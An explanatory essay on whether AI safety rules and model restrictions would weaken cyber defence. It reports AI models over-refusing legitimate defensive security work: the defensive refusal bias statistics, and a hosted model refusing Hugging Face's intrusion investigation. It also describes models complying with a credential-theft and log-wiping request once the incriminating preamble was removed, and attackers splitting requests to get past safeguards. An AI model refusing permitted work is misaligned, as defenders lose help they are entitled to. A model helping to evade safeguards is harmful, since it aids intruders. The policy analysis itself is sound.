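# Would AI safety rules weaken cyber defence?

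## What is in dispute, and how security work uses attack techniques

Cyber defence is the work of protecting computers, networks and software from people who want to break into them. Much of it involves finding weaknesses before an attacker does, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become good at this. The ability is dual-use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders, so developers and governments have begun to limit it. A developer may train a model to refuse some requests, or add a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. A government may forbid a company to offer a model at all. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the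 company switched them off for every customer.

The fear behind such limits appears in a warning that Regan (2026) reported that same month in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. An international alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. Critics reply that the limits would hinder defenders more than attackers, and would leave the capability with governments and the firms they favour. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what defenders do in practice.

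### One flaw, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. On 23 March 2026 Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported one in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. The flaw, called Copy Fail, had been there since 2017. According to Theori (2026), its AI code-reading tool identified the flaw in one hour. Any ordinary user of an affected machine could change four bytes in the system's in-memory copy of a file, and use that change to gain "root", or complete control of the machine.

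A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. A defender and an attacker would both read the code to find the flaw, and their work would be the same up to that point.

The next step, writing an exploit, is also common to both. An exploit is code that makes use of a vulnerability, and Theori's was only 732 bytes long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel...*, the company published it so that defenders could check their own systems and confirm that suppliers' patches worked. The patch, a software change that closes the flaw, undid an optimisation from 2017. Without a working exploit, a maintainer has only a report that may be mistaken, and no direct way to show that the patch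 closed the flaw.

Kernel developers committed the fix on 1 April, but most people get Linux from a distribution, a packaged version such as Debian or Ubuntu, and must wait for that distributor to ship the change. Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the emergency response team of the EU institutions, reported at the time that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* says the major distributions patched before the disclosure. CERT-EU is probably more reliable on this point, because it was telling administrators that day what they could install. Attackers were soon using the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities. Within five days hundreds of further exploits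 had appeared, most apparently AI-made copies of Theori's.

Some organisations defend their systems by hiring penetration testers to break into them and report how they did it. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the work as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Companies also pay outside researchers to find attacks. In December 2025 a flaw known as React2Shell let anyone run code, without logging in, on servers that used part of the popular web software React. Vercel, the company behind a framework built on React, offered $50,000 for each new way round its own firewall. CyberScoop reported that more than 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques, which the company said helped it block more than 6 million exploit attempts.

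Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, objects that AI governance discussions often use "defender" to mean only the people who watch live systems and respond to incidents. Rohlf would also include the engineers who find flaws before the software ships. A flaw-finding model is most useful to these engineers, but a rule that exempted only incident responders would still restrict them.

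### Where the attacker's work departs from the defender's

An attack takes more than an exploit. Copy Fail helps only someone who already has a foothold on the machine. Anthropic noted a similar limit on exploits that its model Claude wrote for the Firefox browser. They worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which contains the damage from such flaws. Defenders and attackers both find flaws and prove that they can be exploited. Their work differs in the other things attackers do.

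A server in Japan shows the difference. Lachlan Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the private report of that flaw to 29 November 2025, the patch to 3 December and the first real public exploit to about 30 hours later. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs what followed on one victim's server. On the afternoon of 5 December, an intruder installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, several groups added backdoors, which let them return, and scheduled tasks that restarted their tools every hour or every minute. More than 100 internet addresses sent the server suspicious requests. The owner learned of the intrusion on the evening of 7 December, from a user who noticed that the website looked wrong.

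The backdoors and scheduled tasks are forms of persistence, the security term for keeping access after the first entry. Ordinary code review and patch testing never require persistence, data theft or the use of an exploit against a third party's systems. A rule could in principle forbid help with these later steps without restricting help with finding flaws.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows where such a line might be drawn by escalating a single request. A user first asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors, which barely helps an attacker. The user then asks for common security flaws, and next for an exploit for each flaw found. The last request is for the model to search the internet for vulnerable machines and run the exploit against them, and it is the only one that involves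 a stranger's computer. Most of the technical work of an attack is already done by the exploit stage, yet Theori's work on Copy Fail went exactly that far.

The line is not always clear, because professional testers sometimes cross it by agreement. A tester imitating a capable intruder may well have to show that persistence or theft would succeed, and permission makes this lawful. The UK government's guidance *Penetration testing* tells public services to establish beforehand whether a supplier has allowed them to examine its systems. That permission depends on a contract, and the text of a request does not prove it. Purpose does not reliably show which side of the line an act falls on either. The people who defaced the Japanese website had put up a warning, in four languages, urging the owner to patch React2Shell.

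Attackers can also split a serious attack into many requests, each nearly harmless alone. Linder and colleagues concede this, and that a user's intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request. They also asked three leading models to collect credentials from cloud storage and wipe the logs, using two different preambles. The models refused the request with the incriminating preamble and complied with the other, so an attacker would simply leave out the incriminating words.

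### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case against restriction runs as follows.

1. Attack and defence draw on the same capability.
2. Rules and safeguards cannot reliably tell the two uses apart.
3. Attackers have substitutes for what a rule withholds.
4. Defenders therefore lose more than attackers.
5. Those who keep the capability are mainly states and the firms they favour.

Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in security, makes the fullest case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). The paper starts from the first premise, that attackers can use the best models to find flaws in software and defenders can use the same models to find and fix those flaws before release. For the third premise, Saxe points to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately. By Saxe's estimate, these trail closed models by only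 a few months, and attackers can remove their safety training. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because these are usually hosted by the developer, whose staff can watch for abuse. Defenders also outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe would therefore open hosted models widely but keep monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response as safeguards.

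In a companion piece, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that defenders were losing before AI arrived. At every company where Saxe had worked, hired testers reached their goals "to an alarming degree". If attackers can already get in when they choose, more zero-days add little to their success, whereas AI agents could finally clear the defenders' backlog of unfixed problems.

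Brian Williamson makes a similar argument in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He is a partner at a London consultancy whose clients have included governments, regulators and technology companies. Williamson calls cyber capability inherently dual-use and quotes the security expert Anne Neuberger, who says the "first steps" of exploiting and defending a network "look exactly the same". Her statement covers only the first steps, which fits the history of Copy Fail and does not rule out regulating later steps. Williamson is more guarded than Saxe on the third premise. He argues that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers, and at worst they put defenders behind.

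The fourth premise does not follow from the first three alone. Defenders can switch models too, as the AI platform Hugging Face did when a hosted model refused to help it investigate an intrusion in July 2026. To reach the conclusion, an advocate has to show that switching is harder for defenders. *The safety penalty* (2026), from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that most security teams lack the hardware and staff to run a large model themselves. They therefore depend on hosted services and have to deal with the refusals, while an attacker can pick a model that does not refuse. The article also recommends workarounds, including a smaller unrestricted model that takes over whenever the main one declines. If those work at tolerable cost, defenders are still at a disadvantage, but they can reduce it by preparing.

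### The case for restriction

People who favour limits can accept the first premise and still reject the fourth. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. If a model finds a thousand flaws, both sides get the same list, and the side that acts on it faster gains. Defenders are often slow to patch. NCSC New Zealand's *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5* names late patching as a contributing factor in a significant proportion of the country's high-impact incidents over five years, and describes attackers still targeting a flaw from 2018. The agency's guidance, *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, warns that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation.

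Saxe's claim that "defenders were already losing" describes much the same condition as New Zealand's late patches. Saxe concludes that defenders need the tools at once, while an advocate of limits concludes that it is a bad time to give attackers anything new. They differ in their guesses about whether defenders will use a new model to fix things faster than attackers use it to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance, and treats how to steer it as an open question. Saxe points out that no visible surge in breaches had followed the spread of AI tools. That is meaningful evidence about the models attackers had by then, but rather weak evidence about stronger ones. Saxe grants that locking down a model may someday make sense.

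Some evidence also suggests that a controlled release can help. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds vulnerabilities. Those firms found and disclosed many more flaws, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, though the number exploited did not change. Early access seems to have let the firms find extra flaws without helping attackers, which is a smaller success than reducing attacks would have been.

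### Removing, delaying and reallocating

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims about what a rule does. A rule may remove a capability, so that nobody has it. It may delay the capability, so that attackers get it later. Or it may reallocate the capability, so that only some people have it.

Saxe's remark that stopping the spread of capability "clearly won't work" is an objection to trying to keep it from attackers altogether, and the existence of open-weight models makes that objection hard to rebut. It is a much weaker objection to trying to delay them. If open-weight models really are a few months behind, restricting a hosted model does nothing now to an attacker who depends on open weights, but openly releasing a stronger model would give that attacker the capability months sooner. Delay is worthwhile only if defenders use the time, and a rule that restricts everyone equally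 denies them the models they would need to do so.

The most developed alternative is reallocation. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", in which developers deliberately favour defenders. They would promote access to low-risk capabilities for everyone, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and control over which functions each user gets, and deny the most dangerous ones by default to all but a few. One managed-access scheme would let a large number of independent security researchers generate exploits under monitoring. The paper shares some of the critics' concerns. It warns of an "offensive overhang" if all defenders are shut out of tools that adversaries are already using, and it acknowledges that denial in its extreme form would leave access only to a model's developers and to governments. In one of its schemes, a government could run the model and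 sell or lend its attacks as a testing service, so that a hospital, for example, would receive a list of its weaknesses without having access to the tool.

One rule can do all three things to different people. Suppose a developer blocks exploit-writing for the public but allows it for vetted firms. The vetted firms keep the capability. An attacker waits a few months for an open-weight model to catch up. A volunteer who maintains widely used software, but isn't on the approved list and doesn't have the hardware to run a large model, has in effect lost the capability.

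### What would test each premise

Case histories such as Copy Fail, and tests of what one model can do in both roles, leave little doubt about the first premise as it applies to finding flaws and writing exploits.

The second calls for controlled experiments that count both the legitimate requests a safeguard blocks (false refusals) and the harmful requests it lets through. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a US college cyber defence competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning, and refused more often when the user said the work was authorised. This is evidence against safeguards that react to vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about systems that check who the user is.

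The evidence for the third premise consists of reports on which models attackers use and measurements of how far open-weight models lag. The reports are inherently incomplete because a developer can see abuse of its own service but not what someone does with a downloaded model.

The fourth is the hardest to test because it compares defenders' losses with attackers' losses. A survey of security researchers can record how a law or a refusal hindered their work, but it can't measure what attackers lost. Better evidence could come from past rules on dual-use technology, the sudden withdrawal of a model, and access programmes with a comparison group, provided someone also measures what attackers did. Researchers can at least work out in theory how large each side's loss would have to be for it to hold.

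Government records bear on the fifth, because they show who received licences and exemptions, who got onto the approved lists, and what the state kept for itself. But it is hard to separate the effects of a rule from the effects of price. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that the defensive benefit goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems, and that another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off. Only the export decision is a rule, and a small hospital that could not afford the model would lack it with or without one.

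## What the proposed rules would restrict

The AI safety rules that lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written so far apply to the companies that build the largest models. Penetration testers and volunteer software maintainers have almost no duties under these rules, which affect them only by changing what those companies offer. The laws already in force mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which takes nothing away from defenders directly. The powers that could make a model unavailable are mostly in bills that Congress has not passed, although the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had that effect without a new law.

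### Safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for measuring and reducing the risk of a catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives the state no power to stop a release. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. Under such a law, a developer could let anyone use its model to write exploits, as long as its plan explained how it had assessed the danger.

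SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most security work. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A defender who asks a model for an exploit and then runs it on a test machine is providing that oversight. The definition could therefore apply to defensive work only when an AI agent acts alone, for example if a testing agent accesses systems without permission.

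The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. The measures it suggests include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. A developer that follows the last suggestion changes who gets the capability, and largely decides for itself which defenders to vet. From August 2026, the AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

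### How the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would cover general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for richer developers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A small model that a security company trains for its own use would fall outside the bill.

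Most of the duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model's part in the incident must also be of a certain kind:

- it gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon";
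- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition doesn't include the term "cyber weapon", and the House bill uses it without defining it. Theori's exploit for Copy Fail would be hard to classify, because a regulator and a security engineer could reasonably disagree about whether it is a weapon or a patch test.

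The bill exempts information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Once Theori had disclosed Copy Fail, a model could have explained the exploit to anyone without adding to the developer's catastrophic risk under the bill. Before the disclosure, the exemption would not have covered help with finding or proving the flaw, because that information was not public. The exemption therefore covers known flaws, which attackers use against organisations that are slow to patch, but not the zero-days that defenders most want to find first.

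The required scale of harm narrows the clause considerably. A request to test one clinic's website could not realistically lead to $1 billion in damage. But the bill considers the risk from the model and its deployment, so a developer has to consider all its users together. If a model can write working exploits for widely used software and millions of people can use it, the developer will struggle to show that it could never contribute to one very large incident.

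A further exemption covers "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If a US agency lawfully used a model to break into a foreign network, the resulting danger would not count as a catastrophic risk. State governments, hospitals, allied countries' security agencies and firms that test systems under contract have no such exemption. This difference gives some support to the critics' claim that safety rules favour states. The practical effect is probably modest, because the exemption gives the government no access that others lack. A developer could still sell the same service to a private tester, but would have to include that tester's use in its risk assessment.

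### Audits, and how the bill counts benefits

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance each year. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

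Under the assessor's standard, mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose an assessor put the yearly chance of a $20 billion incident at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would be $20 million a year, and the model would pass if it saved its users more than that, for instance by finding flaws before attackers did. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, and deaths are much harder to price than property. Still, a developer could count defensive use in favour of a release, and could object that a crude safeguard would destroy part of the benefit.

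The Commerce Department must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor verified falls short of the standard, unless the assessor had pointed out the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. There is no penalty for recommending a safeguard that blocks thousands of legitimate requests, so a cautious assessor would tend to recommend more blocking. The developer chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to recommend less, but a developer that mainly wants to avoid trouble may not press very hard for this.

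The bill also makes it slightly easier to release a model to a few partners than to everyone. A developer must normally publish a report when it deploys a new model, but it may withhold the report if the deployment is confidential for security reasons and it sends a copy to the Commerce Department. This exception could cover an early-access scheme such as Project Glasswing.

### Emergency orders

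The power that matters most to defenders, in section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment, or even its developer's internal use of it, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk, a Secretary could argue that any model that poses one today meets this definition, even if no attack is close. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

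The benefit test does not apply to these orders. An assessor can refer a model to the Secretary only after finding that its mitigation falls short, which involves weighing benefits, but the Secretary can also act without a referral. The section does not require the Secretary to consider what defenders would lose while the model was unavailable.

The timetable is long by the standards of an ongoing attack:

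| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination, with no advance notice if the risk is too pressing | Up to 45 days | Apply within 10 days for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 more |
| Final order | A written finding with its factual basis | 90 days | Sue in the federal district court in Washington |
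| Renewal | A new finding on the current facts | Up to 90 days each time | Sue again |

Courts could review a provisional order before the final order only on constitutional grounds, so defenders could be without a model for 135 days before the first renewal. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. If Saxe is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, attackers could have a comparable model by the time the first final order expired. An order of that length would mostly delay attackers, and defenders who depend on hosted models would temporarily lose access.

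An order can be limited to particular groups of people, particular uses or particular channels of access, and it can apply only where a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could suspend exploit-writing for anonymous accounts and leave it open to vetted security firms, but could also cut off every foreign customer, or everyone. The bill does not require the first order to be the narrowest that would work, although the Secretary must later lift it to the extent that the suspended use would no longer present an imminent risk. That gives defenders a good argument for getting a model back. However, only the developer can apply for a hearing or for the order to end, so a hospital would have to rely on the developer to make its case.

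One clause would restrain the government more than current law does. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8, and a developer could go to court against an order that bypassed it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this exclusivity as a feature of the bill. But an official could still restrict a model for another stated reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, so the clause would not necessarily have prevented the June letter to Anthropic.

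### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review for AI models with strong cyber capabilities. According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are strong enough at cyber work to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together.

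The models that cross this threshold are the ones most useful for finding flaws, so taking part delays a defensive capability by up to a month. It also gives the government access first, then chosen partners, then everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may keep their lead over the public, but it directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make access easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Critics expect these defenders to be among those who lose out. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers are not on the list, though a federal clearinghouse the order also creates may bring them some fixes.

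Section 4 of the order instead targets conduct. It instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers without authorisation. This does not restrict anyone's access to models, and it relies on a distinction security professionals already use, whether the owner gave permission. But it does nothing to stop attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach.

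The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, but by the end of the year practice seems to have moved towards it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise "the Trump administration's current approach". They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

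That Senate bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. A licensing system of this kind delays every new model for both attackers and defenders until the model is approved. How much defenders lose depends on how long approval takes and whether vetted users can use the model in the meantime.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the current proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, so a developer's own security team might have to wait for a model that could find flaws in the company's products. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which would delay stronger flaw-finding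 models for all their users while developers beyond the law's reach carried on. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. The Secretary would therefore hold that power for more than a year without the testing system meant to inform it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on separate talks between Senate leaders, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz has said the talks concern biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, the government could not block a model for its ability to write exploits. Defenders could still lose out because the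 models are general-purpose. Blocking one because it could help to make a pathogen would also deny defenders its help in finding software flaws.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the House bill, the suspension would come first and the court months later. Under Anthropic's draft, defenders would presumably keep the model until the government had made its case, and so would any attackers already using it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

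### Exports and open weights

Export rules are reallocation almost by definition, because they sort users by nationality or location. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would extend US export controls to the use of controlled technology over a network. Its main target is foreign access to advanced American chips through cloud services. Attackers and defenders in a targeted country would both find it harder to rent computing power for training or running a large model, including defenders who had turned to an open-weight model after losing access to a hosted one. The number of defenders affected would depend on which countries and uses the Commerce Department chose to control.

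Neither SB 53 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act prohibits developers from publishing a model's weights, or parameters. The text before the U.S. House treats publication as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report and may prompt a new assessment. An emergency order could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

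An order under these provisions would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. If a security company had built a scanning tool on the model in partnership with the developer, the company would probably have to stop. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently would probably not be bound, and a criminal abroad would ignore the order. An order issued after the weights were published would do little to hinder attackers and could still deprive defenders of new versions, support and hosted access. An order issued before publication would at least delay attackers who wait for open weights.

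### Status in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the bill, pressed for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also sought new wording on the containment of AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The House was slow to act on AI in general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor as of 17 September.

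On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill and that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Obernolte's office had defended that provision as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Without it, a developer could face both state and federal duties.

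| Rule | Status | Direct effect on defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | None |
| EU code of practice | Published 2025, voluntary | Can reallocate, if developers open models to vetted users first |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary review | Delays by up to 30 days before partners get access, and reallocates early access |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Pending in committee | Emergency orders can remove for a time, delay or reallocate |
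| FRONTIER Act, updated version | Summary released in November | Includes a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Delays until approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Delays until testing, and can remove |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | No text as of mid-September | Would include a power to block |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision in October | Can remove, after a court hearing |
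| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January | Reallocates by nationality or location |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How a law can lead to more blocking

A law that names no security task can still change what a model will do for a security team. A developer may have to pay if it answers a request and harm follows. If it refuses a legitimate request, the cost falls mostly on the defender. Let *v* be the developer's profit from answering, *p* the probability that the answer leads to a harm it must pay for, and *L* the size of that payment. On money alone, the developer will answer only if

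*v* > *p* × *L*.

If the profit is 10 cents and the payment would be $10 million, the developer should refuse whenever *p* is above 1 in 100 million. Doubling the liability halves that threshold. The defender's benefit from the answer, such as keeping a hospital network running, affects the calculation only through what the defender is willing to pay.

The proposals would create this pressure in different ways. The July FRONTIER Act gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue its developer. Its pressure would come from the threat of an emergency order, which could take a product off the market. Disobeying the order would carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care that, as Stan describes it, would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The SAFE AI Act would make developers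 liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording applies more to what an AI agent does by itself than to what a person does with a model's answer. It would probably lead developers to restrict automated penetration testing, where an agent may go outside the agreed systems, sooner than code review.

Besides blocking requests, a developer can reduce its liability by checking who its users are, watching for abuse and keeping records. Liability could therefore lead more developers to limit access to vetted users, which would suit a large security company with a compliance department better than a volunteer maintainer.

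There is little direct evidence that this has happened with AI. The best single case is the June 2026 shutdown, when Anthropic cut off far more customers than the government's order named, but the company was obeying an order rather than guarding against a lawsuit. A case outside AI is closer to liability. Within days of Congress passing FOSTA, a 2018 law that exposed websites to liability for facilitating sex trafficking, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire US personals section. However, personals were a minor part of Craigslist's business, whereas coding and security work are important to AI developers, so they have more reason to keep serving those customers.

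The false refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias* could have come from the developers' own safety policies, concern for their reputation or clumsy training, so they do not establish that a law would have the same effect. To isolate a law's effect, researchers would have to give the same defensive requests to comparable models before and after it took effect, or compare developers just above and just below its size threshold. SB 53 offers one opportunity for such a test, though perhaps a poor one, because it fines developers for breaking their own published plans and largely lets them decide what those plans contain.

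## Theory: when a restriction hurts defenders more than attackers

The fourth premise in the case against restriction is that defenders lose more than attackers. Whether this is true depends on how much each side relied on the restricted AI model and on what was already slowing that side down. Mathematical models of the contest can show how much attackers would have to lose to offset a given loss to defenders.

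### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence, when both sides grow stronger at once, as they might if both used the same AI model. In their model of software flaws, each side finds some of a program's flaws at random, and a flaw becomes a zero-day for the attacker if the defender has missed it. If the program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *x* and the defender *y*, the attacker can expect

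*x* × (1 − *y*/*N*)

zero-days. Suppose there are 10 flaws and each side finds 2. The defender has missed 80% of the flaws, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each side finds 5, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds 8, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all 10 the attacker has none. Growth on both sides therefore helps attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for ground invasions, where an army large enough to hold the whole border leaves no gap to attack.

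A restriction reduces the number of vulnerabilities each side finds. Halving each side's finds from 4 to 2 lowers the expected number of zero-days from 2.4 to 1.6, but halving them from 8 to 4 raises it from 1.6 to 2.4. Even a rule that reduced both sides' finds equally would hurt defenders if they had been close to finding every vulnerability.

Defenders probably aren't close to finding and fixing every flaw yet. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities that nobody can practically find and fix in full. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) describes the rate of new finds as falling roughly as 1/*t*^*k*, where *t* is the time spent searching. For basic fuzzing, which feeds a program many inputs to make it crash, *k* is about 3, and the total number of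 finds has a limit. For groups of human researchers, *k* is about 0.4, so searching ten times as long turns up about four times as many flaws, with no apparent limit.

If AI models search like fuzzers, speeding them up lets a company clear its software of flaws before release, but if they search like people, they may keep finding new flaws for years. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post, argues that severe flaws tend to be easy to spot once someone reads the right code, and expects AI discovery to favour defence in the long run. But today's models read code much as human reviewers do, which is some reason to doubt that the supply of flaws will run out soon.

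Finding flaws is only part of security work. Withers thinks AI tends to favour defenders overall, because it can watch large networks continuously and respond at machine speed. Rohlf (2024) agrees in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, reasoning that defenders have more to gain because defence has been expensive and attack cheap. Withers also warns that overly restrictive regulation could block defensive uses whose benefits exceed their risks.

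Withers describes three developments that could shift the advantage to attackers. The best models may become so expensive to run that a defender can't afford to check every system, while an attacker only needs to check a few. AI may carry out entire sophisticated attacks without the months of human preparation they have needed. And attackers can tolerate unreliable tools, whereas a faulty automatic defence may shut down the business it protects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows their adoption in critical sectors but does not slow attackers.

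Withers still considered fully autonomous hackers speculative in September 2025. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a campaign this year in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits against PaperCut, a print-management program.

### A race for each flaw

A simple race shows what a rule does to the two sides. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Attackers exploit a flaw at rate *A* and defenders fix it at rate *F*, and whoever gets there first wins. If each side has a constant chance of success per day, the share of flaws that attackers exploit first is

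*A* / (*A* + *F*).

Cosandal and colleagues use the same formula for the race to discover a flaw. With *A* = 1 and *F* = 4 per month, an attacker would need a month on average and a defender about a week, so attackers would find the flaw first 20% of the time.

Suppose a rule cuts the attackers' rate by a fraction *a* and the defenders' rate by a fraction *d*. The rule multiplies the ratio of attackers' wins to defenders' wins, which was *A*/*F*, by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *d*). That factor is above 1 exactly when *d* is larger than *a*. So in this race, the fourth premise is true if the rule slows defenders proportionally more than attackers, whatever their initial rates.

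| Rule | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Share exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
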